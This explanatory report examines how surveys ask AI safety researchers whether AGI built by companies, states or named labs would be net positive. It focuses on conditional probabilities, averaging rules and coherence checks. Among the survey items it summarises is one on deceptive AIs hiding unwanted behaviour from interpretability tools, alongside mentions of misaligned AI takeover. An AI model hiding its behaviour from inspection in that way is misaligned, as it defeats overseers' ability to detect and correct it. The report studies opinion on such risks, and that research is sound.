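# Surveying AI safety researchers on which developers would produce net-positive AGI: conditional probabilities, averaging and question wording

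## What is a survey asking when it asks whether a given developer's AGI would be good?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at human level or better across a wide range of tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and a government could try too. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about whether AGI would turn out well for humanity. The outcome might depend on who builds it, so survey organisers have sometimes asked about developers separately. They ask how likely the result is to be good if a company, a state or one particular laboratory builds AGI.

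"Developer" here means whoever builds AGI, whether a named laboratory, a type of organisation or a state. The usual phrase for a good result is "net positive", which means better for humanity's long-term future than a baseline world, such as one in which nobody ever builds AGI. The answer is the probability that the outcome will be better than the baseline, so it doesn't show how much better or worse the respondent thinks the outcome might be. A respondent who expects either a modest improvement or human extinction, at even odds, will answer 50%, and so will one who gives even odds to a golden age or a mild disappointment.

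### The probabilities involved

A figure like 50% is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident one person is that something is true. It can't be an ordinary frequency, because nobody has built AGI repeatedly and counted how often it went well. The traditional way to explain such a number is with bets. If you think 40 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your subjective probability of rain is 40%. Someone else can look at the same sky and say 70% without making an arithmetic mistake.

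Each person's probabilities do have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives rain a 40% chance, for example, must give no rain 60%. Probabilities that obey rules like this are called coherent. Coherence is a weak requirement, since a person can be coherent and badly wrong, but it is the only one an outsider can check without knowing how the future turns out.

Developer-by-developer questions involve three kinds of probability that are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. Suppose a respondent imagines 100 futures in which someone builds AGI, all of which she considers equally likely. A company builds it first in 70 of them, and a state does in the other 30. She thinks 35 of the company futures and 6 of the state futures are net positive.

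| Who builds AGI | Futures | Net positive futures | Probability of a good outcome given this developer | Probability of this developer and a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company | 70 | 35 | 35/70 = 50% | 35/100 = 35% |
| A state | 30 | 6 | 6/30 = 20% | 6/100 = 6% |
| Anyone | 100 | 41 | 41/100 = 41% | |

The 50% and the 20% are conditional probabilities. To find one, the respondent considers only the futures in which the supposition holds. Mathematicians write the first as P(good | company), where the bar means "given that". The 35% and the 6% are joint probabilities, the first written P(company and good). To find one, she counts how many of all 100 futures have both things happen. The 41% is the overall probability of a good outcome, given that someone builds AGI.

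The conditional and the joint figure differ by a factor that has nothing to do with how good the developer is. That factor is the developer weight, the probability that this developer is the one that builds AGI, given that someone does. In the example it is 70% for companies and 30% for states, and

P(company and good) = P(company) × P(good | company) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

A joint probability can therefore be low because the respondent distrusts the developer or because she thinks it is unlikely to build AGI. Suppose she changed her mind and gave a small non-profit laboratory, whose researchers she admires, a 1% chance of building it. She might put the conditional probability of a good outcome at 95%, and the joint probability would still be under 1%. Anyone who read that figure as her opinion of the laboratory would wrongly conclude that she distrusts it.

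In English, a small change in wording can turn a question about a joint probability into one about a conditional probability. The answer to "How likely is it that a company builds AGI and it goes well?" is the joint probability, while the answer to "If a company builds AGI, how likely is it to go well?" is the conditional one. A respondent in a hurry could easily confuse the two and give the wrong probability.

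Most people who might use these figures are choosing between developers, so they need the conditional probabilities. An engineer with offers from two laboratories wants to compare the future if one succeeds with the future if the other does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a survey of machine-learning researchers about their trust in companies, militaries, international bodies and others, notes that technical researchers can choose to work for organisations that share their values. A philanthropist deciding which laboratory's safety team to fund has a similar problem, as does a legislator deciding whether to leave AGI to private firms, restrict them, or bring the work into a state project. The overall probability doesn't help any of these people much, because it averages over the options they are comparing.

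### Kran's survey on LessWrong

A small survey from 2022 shows how these distinctions come up in practice. Esben Kran posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning well, where the risks of AI are a constant subject. The exact day is uncertain, but the post was up by 28 March 2022. On that date, according to *Surveys*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anson Ho invited readers there to fill in a revised version, and his invitation linked back to Kran's post. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worry about AI.)

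Kran and Ho mainly wanted to know how people come to take AI risk seriously, or fail to. People in their circles had been arguing about how to present the case to newcomers, and Kran and Ho thought some data would help. Most of the questions were therefore about the respondents: when they first heard of AI safety, what they thought of it then, which arguments convinced them now, and their occupation, age and country. Kran planned to compare those answers with the probabilities that people gave. The items about who develops AGI were a small part of the survey, which may be why nobody had worked out in advance exactly how they should relate to each other.

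The intended respondents were a broader group than AI safety researchers. Kran's original post described them as people engaged with AI safety, and he planned a separate version for people outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities. By the time of the revision, Ho was inviting anyone in those two communities, whether or not they were involved in AI safety. Kran and Ho circulated the survey on the forums and in a Facebook group for AI safety discussion, among other places, and hoped for about 100 responses. Kran had first tested the form on three or four people from the target group and changed it a good deal as a result.

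The revised form went out under the name of Apart Research, an AI safety group. According to its introduction, the form would take five to ten minutes to complete. The introduction also defined three terms. AI safety covered technical research as well as strategy, policy and governance. AGI systems were those "able to produce human-level performance on a wide range of tasks". Transformative AI meant systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Because AGI was defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its possible effect on society, a respondent could reasonably give the two different odds. The introduction also included a warning that some questions were deliberately ambiguous.

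In the original version, respondents gave their odds for a list of statements, including that AGI would lead to a net positive future and that it would lead to a net negative one. They also gave their odds that the result would be net positive given that large companies develop AGI, and given that nation states do. Respondents chose from seven percentages (under 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and over 99%) or passed. In the revised version, they also gave odds on when transformative AI would arrive, and on whether AGI would be net beneficial for humanity's long-term future if someone developed it today.

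Readers of the post objected, among other things, that "net positive" had no stated baseline, that the form didn't make clear whether the probabilities were conditional, that the percentage options had large gaps between them, that the form mixed AGI with transformative AI, and that AGI arriving "today" was too improbable to suppose. Kran accepted much of this criticism. When one reader suggested reading "net positive" as a comparison with a world where AGI can never be built, he replied that he and his collaborators read it the same way, though they had by then changed the framing. He also replaced the list of occupations with a free-text answer, and a question about how many books, posts and films people had consumed with one about which learning tasks they had completed.

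### "Independent" probabilities and the averaging rule

One commenter asked whether the probabilities were "contingent or independent". The commenter's example was a respondent who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI happening, and a 50% chance that it is net negative if it does. Should that respondent select 25% or 50% for the statement that AGI will lead to a net negative future?

The joint probability that AGI arrives and is net negative is 25%, and the conditional probability that it is net negative given that it arrives is 50%. Either is a sensible answer to the statement as worded on the form. Kran replied that respondents should think of the probabilities independently, given whatever assumptions each statement needed. This statement requires AGI to exist, so the respondent should assume that it does and answer 50%.

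He used the same word when a reader asked what a "net positive" or "net negative" future should be compared with. His reply addressed the items on companies and states instead and, as another reader pointed out, did not give a baseline. He called these "independent probabilities" and explained that respondents should answer the government item with their expectation that AGI is net positive, given that governments develop it. He added that the answers about large companies and nation states should average to the answer about AGI in general.

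"Independent" has a technical meaning in probability theory, and it isn't the one Kran needed. Two events are statistically independent when learning that one of them has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For a developer and an outcome this means

P(good | company) = P(good),

where P(good) is the overall probability, with the existence of AGI taken for granted. The respondent in the table does not believe this. Her overall figure is 41%, and it rises to 50% if she learns that a company built AGI and falls to 20% if she learns that a state did. If she did regard the outcome as independent of the developer, she would write 41% three times. The averaging rule would then hold trivially, and there would be no point in asking her more than once.

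The two suppositions themselves can't be called independent either. If a company is the first to build AGI, then a state is not, so learning that a company was first reduces the probability that a state was first to zero. Events that exclude each other are never statistically independent, unless one of them had zero probability to begin with.

Kran seems to have meant that respondents should suppose each statement's premise is true and not lower their answer because they find the premise unlikely. That is the right way to report a conditional probability. But a respondent who knows some statistics might read "independent" in the technical sense and conclude that the answers ought to match. The survey could have avoided the word by asking, "Suppose that a government has developed AGI. How likely is it that the outcome is net positive?"

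Kran also called the government answer "additive" to the general one, which makes his meaning a little less clear. Joint probabilities add up to the overall figure (35% and 6% make 41% in the table), but by his explanation he was asking for conditional ones. Whether conditional probabilities should average to the overall figure is less obvious, and depends on how likely each developer is to build AGI first.

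### Whether anyone published the results

Kran and Ho said that they would publish the results and their analysis on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but no published results can be found. The Effective Altruism Forum's list of posts by Kran between April 2022 and June 2024 contains no write-up of this survey, and neither does LessWrong's *Surveys* index, which runs into 2026. Neither list covers everything on its site, so a write-up could exist under another name or without the right tag.

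The data may well exist. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone offered to privately share anonymised results from several surveys, including a "70 respondent in-depth survey on attitudes towards AI risk arguments". The commenter also offered feedback from the Alignment Jams, a series of hackathons that Kran advertised on the forum. The subject of the 70-respondent survey fits, and its size is plausible for organisers who had hoped for about 100, but the comment doesn't confirm that it is the same survey.

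Kran and Ho changed the form while people were answering it (one commenter complained about this) and told those who had completed the earlier version that they didn't need to fill in the new one. Unless they kept the two sets of responses separate, an analyst would have to sort out answers to two questionnaires, including two framings of what counts as a good outcome.

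## What have AI safety researchers been asked so far?

Kran's items on companies and nation states were unusual. Most people who have surveyed AI safety researchers have asked for a single probability of disaster, regardless of who builds AGI, or for agreement with statements about risk. Some surveys cover particular developers, but their respondents were mostly not AI safety researchers, and the answers were trust scores, grades or forecasts of who will build AGI first.

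### The February 2026 survey

The most recent survey of people who lead work in the field, from February 2026, covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve). The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 attendees who agreed to make their answers public, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

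It is tempting to subtract 25% from 100% and conclude that the typical attendee gives AGI a 75% chance of being net positive. But the question doesn't suppose that anyone has built AGI. It doesn't even mention AI, so a respondent could count a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The possibility that AGI never arrives probably matters little for this group, since 73% of them expected at least even odds of AGI by the end of 2035. (For the timing question, the organisers defined AGI as a system that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.)

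A bigger problem is that some futures are neither catastrophes under this question nor net positive. For example, humanity might survive and stay in control but end up worse off than it would have been without AGI. Some attendees also thought that disempowerment might not make the future bad, including one who put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher. So the probability of a net positive outcome could be above or below 75%, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

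Attendees also rated whether the existential risk community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power permanently, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, scored −0.14. As part of the event, some attendees had already read memos arguing for more work on human takeover, which may have raised its score a little.

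This part of the survey is the most relevant to comparing developers, because if the danger is that someone uses AGI to seize power, it matters a great deal who has it. However, the organisers didn't ask which companies or governments the attendees were worried about.

### Two surveys published in 2021

The older surveys contain more of the elements that a question about developers needs. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and several research institutes, including his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Forty-four of them replied.

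Both questions concerned the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the median answer was 20% (mean about 30%). In the other, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the median answer was 30% (mean about 40%).

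Bensinger described a baseline, which Kran's form did not. In the question about research, he asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except for a huge effort on AI safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone builds AGI. This is a far more demanding comparison than "net positive" usually suggests. A future could be much better than one without AGI and still be drastically worse than the future of that very careful world. Someone could therefore consistently answer 60% to Bensinger and give AGI a 90% chance of being net positive.

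Even with the baseline spelled out, respondents read the questions in different ways. One answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, but explained that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another couldn't tell which two worlds the deployment question compared, and picked one of the possible readings.

The comments also show that some respondents factored in their beliefs about developers when answering questions that don't name any. One gave a higher figure for the deployment question because the people who build AGI might ignore the recommendations of safety research. Another worried that the builder would apply a good solution badly, or not at all. A third, who gave 98% and 96%, thought there was a large chance that the deployers wouldn't care.

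The clearest case is a respondent who answered 15% to the question about research and 30% to the one about deployment. This person had assumed that the ten thousand researchers in the comparison world would give a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, and that the builders might not follow it. If the researchers built the AGI themselves, the comparison world would do better, our own would look worse by comparison, and the 15% would rise to about 30%.

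Answers also differed widely between workplaces. When Bensinger later split the answers about deployment by employer, the mean was 80% among respondents from MIRI, of whom there were only five, and about 21% among those from OpenAI. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to his question about research. Among the respondents who best fitted that description, only 11 of 19 (58%) did.

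Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published the other survey in June 2021, using answers collected in August 2020. They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which they defined as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Both were lower than Bensinger's, although one would expect them to be higher because the definition covers wars and deliberate misuse as well as misaligned systems. The two samples overlapped only partly and the answer formats differed, and either could account for some of the gap.

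They then asked respondents for the probability again, supposing that people aligned with longtermism (the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), effective altruism or rationality put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, and that nothing else important changed. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. These respondents evidently thought their own community's work mattered a lot, as one might expect. The design is still useful here because a question about developers has the same structure. The outcome stays fixed, the respondent supposes that one fact is different, and the change in her answer shows how much she thinks that fact matters.

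In another part of the survey, the supposition was that the catastrophe had already happened. Respondents then gave the probability of each of five explanations:

- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking take control from humans;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
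- developments in AI make a war between humans worse;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The survey also included an option for other scenarios, similar to "any other developer" in a list of AGI builders. It had the highest median, at 20%, while the five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%. Respondents disagreed a lot, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die).

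Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked how likely it is that war was the cause, given a catastrophe. A developer survey needs the reverse conditional, which in this example is how likely a catastrophe is, given a war. A respondent who thinks such a war would almost certainly be catastrophic, but is very unlikely to happen, should give a low answer to the first question and a high answer to the second.

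### Surveys that measure agreement

Other researchers have asked how strongly respondents agree with a statement instead of asking for probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, so about one in ten replied. He defined AGI as AI better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists, a stricter standard than human-level performance.

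Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", the mean was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among industry respondents. Safety researchers also strongly disagreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, with a mean of 1.29 compared with 2.93 among academics.

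The gaps are large, but only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through the fellowship where Field did the study. The group probably had only seven people, because all nine of its published means equal a whole number of sevenths, to two decimal places. Although the paper has P(doom) in its title, respondents rated statements instead of giving a probability, and none of the nine statements concerns who builds AGI.

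The polls on "alignment controversies" from the summer of 2026 mix agreement and probability. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, organised the polls. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) launched the first round in June, and *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* followed at the end of July. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 named researchers responded privately to 14 statements. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes on those statements and one more.

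The scale ran from −5 to +5. Most forum voters (84%) agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings, while the researchers were nearly evenly divided, with a mean of +0.4. The researchers leaned towards the view that extra work on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, is more valuable than extra work on existential risks (+1.2), while the forum voters leaned against it (−1.2). Several of the 14 researchers specialise in animals, digital minds or s-risks, which probably explains much of this difference.

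CaML told voters that their percentage agreement with a statement was their credence in it, meaning the subjective probability that it was true. That works for statements that will turn out to be either true or false, but less well for one that CaML included, "We are making good progress in the AI S-risk space". A vote near the middle could mean that the voter is 50% confident that progress is good, or quite sure that it is mediocre. CaML acknowledged that it couldn't tell neutral voters from uncertain ones. One reader declined to answer because, depending on the definition of "post-AGI", he could say that the world already was or never would be. He wanted CaML to make the questions precise enough for a forecasting site to accept.

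Two other surveys did not cover how AGI would turn out under particular developers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers on their demographics, personality traits and opinions on the field. *New Survey*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports how far 51 experts agreed with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do. The statements treated laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a group, so the responses do not show what the experts thought of each one.

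### Trust in particular developers

The best-known survey of opinions about named developers is in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Baobao Zhang and colleagues carried it out in September and October 2019. They contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire. Most weren't AI safety researchers. Only 15% called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, and the questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of what that meant.

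Each respondent saw five organisations drawn at random from a longer list. Respondents were asked to suppose that these organisations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

Non-governmental scientific organisations and a hypothetical intergovernmental research body scored highest, with means above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the other companies. They gave low scores to Facebook, the Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in an earlier survey with a similar scale.

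In 2019, Anthropic didn't exist, and OpenAI had only just announced its move from a non-profit to a hybrid that could pay investors a limited profit. Any trust respondents expressed in OpenAI then applied to an organisation with a different structure and a much smaller business than it has now.

### Grades for company safety practices

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including questionnaire answers from five of them. Seven experts, among them the AI safety researchers Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The six areas ranged from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute averaged the grades within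 each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential Safety grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
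| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

"Existential Safety" is the area closest to the subject of a developer survey. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of its own systems for misalignment, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The area counts for one sixth of the overall score, so a company that went from a D+ to an A in it would gain (4.0 − 1.3)/6 = 0.45 points overall. The company would gain the same amount from the same improvement in information sharing, where one of the ten indicators is whether the company filled in the institute's questionnaire.

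### Why a trust score or a grade is not a probability

Neither kind of number is a probability, though either can easily be made to look like one. The United Nations' trust score of 1.74 is 58% of the maximum of 3, but no respondent gave a 58% chance of anything. "A fair amount of trust" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so two people who choose it may have quite different odds in mind.

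The trust question is also about whose interests an organisation would serve. A respondent might be sure that the United Nations would act in the public interest but also sure that it would lose control of the system. She should then rate it highly on trust and give a low conditional probability of a good outcome.

Grades have a related problem. The reviewers judged what companies do now, mostly from public evidence, but how much those practices matter depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe. Two reviewers might agree that Anthropic deserves a C+. One might think AGI will be fairly easy to control, and put the chance of a good outcome at 90% if Anthropic builds it and 85% if Mistral does. The other might think nobody has any idea how to control AGI, and put both at 5%. They could agree on every grade in the table and still give very different answers to a developer survey.

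Someone estimating a conditional probability could reasonably raise or lower it after reading these grades, but the grades don't show by how much. Nobody can check them against an overall figure either. If a respondent gives a trust score of 2 to companies and 1 to states, no rule determines how much she should trust "whoever builds AGI". Conditional probabilities do have to be consistent with an overall probability, and an outsider can check whether they are.

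### Forecasts of who will build AGI

Forecasting sites supply the other input, the developer weights. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August of that year, has predictions from 61 forecasters. They gave Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent company) 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, which leaves 26% for everyone else. The question stays open until the end of 2075, so these probabilities can still change. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

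*Poll Results on AGI*, a LessWrong post, describes a poll with 74 voters. Of those who voted on the statement that a corporate or academic lab is likely to build AGI before any state does, 75% agreed. None of these forecasts covers whether the result would be good, since a forecaster could give Alphabet 34.6% and be either hopeful or fearful about that prospect.

Traders in another Manifold market, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, assume the catastrophe has happened and bet on who built the AI. Like Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's question about scenarios, this starts from a catastrophe and works back to its cause, so it doesn't fill the gap. The answers are easy to misread as a ranking of how dangerous the developers are.

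The respondent from the earlier example shows why. She imagined 100 futures with AGI, of which 59 were not net positive. Companies built AGI in 35 of those 59 and states in 24, so if she learned that things had gone badly, she would think a company was the more likely culprit, at 35/59 = 59%. Yet she considers companies the safer builders. Companies account for most of the bad futures only because they account for most of the futures. To recover her opinion of companies, one has to combine her answer with the developer weight and with her overall probability of a bad outcome:

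P(bad | company) = P(bad) × P(company | bad) / P(company) = 0.59 × 0.59 / 0.70 ≈ 0.50.

The same calculation for states gives 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.30, about 0.8. So a survey that asked for blame could, in principle, yield the conditional probabilities if it also collected the other two numbers from the same people.

The Manifold market can't support that calculation. Only a handful of people had traded on it, and the listed shares, led by Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, add up to 365%, when they would have to total 100% if exactly one organisation could be responsible. Kendiukhov announced the market in *AI Doom Markets* when it was still empty and warned that its probabilities were meaningless at that point. His own pick was Anthropic, because he expected it to be the first to set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a reason to give Anthropic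 a large developer weight, but it doesn't show that AGI from Anthropic would be more dangerous than AGI from anyone else.

No published survey of experts appears to give the probability of a good outcome if a given named developer builds AGI. Individuals sometimes offer such estimates. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of "massively catastrophic misalignment" below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic builds the first AGI, but gave a single bound for all three laboratories. Kran's items come closest in form, although they concern companies and nation states in general.

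## Should one person's developer-by-developer answers average to the overall answer?

Kran expected a respondent's answers about large companies and nation states to average to her answer about AGI in general. He was nearly right. If she is coherent, her conditional probabilities do average to her overall probability, but each one counts in proportion to its developer weight. Companies and states count equally only if she thinks they are equally likely to build AGI. (This is a rule for one person's answers. Averaging over a group brings in further complications.)

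### The law of total probability

Suppose a respondent gives developer weights of 60% to a company, 30% to a state and 10% to any other developer. She thinks the chance of a good outcome is 70% if a company builds AGI, 50% if a state does and 10% if anyone else does.

Picture 100 equally likely futures in which someone builds AGI. Each good future has exactly one builder, so she can count the good futures under each builder and add up the counts. Companies build AGI in 60 futures, and 70% of those, or 42, are good. States build it in 30, of which 15 are good, and other developers in 10, of which 1 is good. That makes 58 good futures out of 100. In symbols,

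P(good) = P(company) × P(good | company) + P(state) × P(good | state) + P(other) × P(good | other)

= (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.58.

This is the law of total probability. The plain average of her three conditional probabilities is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.43. That is 15 points too low, because it gives "any other developer" the same weight as a company, although she thinks a company is six times as likely to build AGI.

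Her joint probabilities, 42%, 15% and 1%, add up to the same 58%. Her conditional probabilities add up to 130%, which can't be a probability, but their weighted average is 58%. So although Kran used both "additive" and "average", only "average" fits his questions, as long as it means a weighted average.

### When a plain average gives the right answer

The error in the plain average depends on how the weights and the conditional probabilities go together. If there are n developers on the list,

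P(good) − plain average = the sum, over developers, of (weight − 1/n) × (conditional probability − plain average).

A developer adds to this sum if the respondent gives it more than an equal share of the probability and thinks it is safer than average, or gives it less than an equal share and thinks it is less safe than average. In the example, the three terms are about 0.071, −0.002 and 0.078, which add up to the missing 15 points.

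The sum is zero if all the weights are equal or all the conditional probabilities are equal. Otherwise, the terms cancel out only if the weights and the conditional probabilities are uncorrelated across the list. For example, weights of 50%, 25% and 25% with conditional probabilities of 50%, 70% and 30% give an overall probability of 50%, the same as the plain average.

An organiser can't count on one person's developer-by-developer answers averaging to her overall answer. One respondent might think that careful developers fall behind, so the ones she trusts get low weights and her overall answer is below the plain average. Another might think that the leading laboratories attract the best safety researchers, which would raise her overall answer above the plain average.

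With only two developers, as in Kran's survey, the error is simply

(company's weight − 0.5) × (company's conditional probability − state's conditional probability).

The respondent in the first table of this report gave companies a weight of 70% and conditional probabilities of 50% for companies and 20% for states. Her plain average is 35%, which is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 points, below the correct 41%. If she thought it hardly mattered who built AGI, the plain average would be nearly right whatever her weights. It can be far off only for respondents who think the developer matters a lot, and their answers are the most relevant to a developer survey.

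### A test that needs no weights

Kran's rule would be a poor way to look for mistakes, since it would flag many coherent respondents. A better test, which also doesn't require the weights, is to check that the overall answer is no lower than the lowest conditional answer and no higher than the highest, because a weighted average always falls within that range. Assuming that only companies and states could build AGI, someone who answers 50% for companies, 20% for states and 60% for AGI in general has contradicted herself, however likely she thinks each builder is.

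Jaynes (1994), in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, derives this from the basic rules of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called the property "conglomerability". Some theorists have argued that it can fail when the list of possibilities is infinite, which Jaynes attributed to careless reasoning about infinity. That dispute doesn't matter here because lists of AGI developers are finite.

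The test still works when answers are rounded. Kran agreed to tell people to pick the nearest of his seven percentages. If a respondent's overall probability lies between her two conditional ones, it will still lie between them after she rounds all three, although two of them may end up equal.

### The weights a respondent implies

Two conditional answers and an overall answer also reveal how likely the respondent must think each developer is, if she is coherent. Rearranging the law for a company and a state gives

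company's weight = (overall − state's conditional) / (company's conditional − state's conditional).

For answers of 41%, 20% and 50%, this is 21/30, or 70%. If she had followed Kran's rule and answered 35% overall, it would have been 50%. Many people would reject that figure if asked directly. In the LessWrong poll mentioned earlier, for instance, most voters thought a corporate or academic lab would probably reach AGI before any state.

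When the two conditional answers are close together, a small change in the overall answer greatly changes the implied weight. If the conditional answers are 50% for companies and 45% for states, an overall answer of 47% implies a weight of 40% for companies, and an overall answer of 49% implies 80%. Few people could say which of those two overall answers they meant. Rounding can also distort the weight. On Kran's scale, the answers 50%, 20% and 41% become 50%, 25% and 50%, which raises the implied weight for companies from 70% to 100%.

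With three or more developers, the answers no longer determine the weights. Conditional probabilities of 70%, 50% and 10% and an overall probability of 58% are consistent with the weights in the worked example, but also with weights of 40%, 60% and 0%, or 80%, 0% and 20%. The company's weight could be anything from 40% to 80%, so an organiser who wants to know it has to ask respondents for it directly.

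Passing the range test once doesn't show that a respondent is coherent. Suppose someone gives the answers above (50%, 20% and 41%) for a net positive outcome, then answers a question about human extinction with 10% if a company builds AGI, 30% if a state does and 25% overall. Both sets of answers pass, but the first implies a weight of 70% for companies and the second a weight of 25%.

A bet shows the contradiction. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if the outcome is net positive and £1.50 if humanity goes extinct. By her own figures, the ticket is worth 65p if a company builds AGI (50p + 15p) and 65p if a state does (20p + 45p). Yet she values it at 78.5p (41p + 37.5p) when she doesn't know who will build AGI. Lester Dubins proved a general result about such cases, which *On the equivalence of conglomerability and disintegrability for unbounded random variables* extends. Dubins's result implies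 that a person who passes the range test for every such ticket must be using one set of weights throughout.

### What to do when the numbers don't fit

A failed check shows that at least one number has to change, but not which one. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written with help from Rajashree Agrawal, gives an example of someone who first puts the probability of an event at 10%. She then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the first event would be if the related one happened and if it didn't. Combining those answers gives 13%. (A 25% chance of the related event, with 40% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, would produce that figure.) The post treats the gap as a sign that thinking about the related event was informative, since it changed her mind. On this view, someone whose answers about developers don't match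 her overall answer may have thought harder about the developer questions.

An organiser can also ask her to reconsider. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees*, in a survey about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Participants estimated that risk, the probability of several warning signs, and the risk given each sign. The survey software checked that the overall risk was greater than the joint probability of the sign and extinction, and asked participants to revise their answers if it wasn't.

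The same check works in a survey that covers only one developer. If a respondent gives companies a 70% weight and a 50% chance of a good outcome, her overall probability must be at least the joint probability of 35%. It also can't exceed 65%, because the other 30% of futures can add at most 30 points. McCaslin and colleagues checked only the lower limit. The upper limit would rarely have mattered for the forecasters who took the full survey, since they all put the risk of extinction below 1%, but it matters when the overall answer could be anything from 5% to 95%.

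Calculating either limit requires the weight. In the interviews before the survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to estimate the overall risk and the risk given some event, but not how likely the event was. They later wrote that they should have asked. If the weight is unknown and could be very small, one conditional answer is compatible with any overall answer between 0% and 100%.

### Missing developers

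The law of total probability applies here only if, in every future where somebody builds AGI, exactly one developer on the list builds it. The list must therefore include every developer that could build AGI, and no two of them can both build it in the same future.

Kran's two items probably didn't cover every possible developer. AGI could also come from a small company, a university, a charity or an international body. Suppose a respondent gives companies a 60% weight, states 20% and everyone else 20%, with conditional probabilities of 50%, 20% and 95%. Her overall probability is 30% + 4% + 19% = 53%. If the survey asks her only about companies and states, her overall answer is higher than both conditional answers, so she fails the range test even though she has made no mistake.

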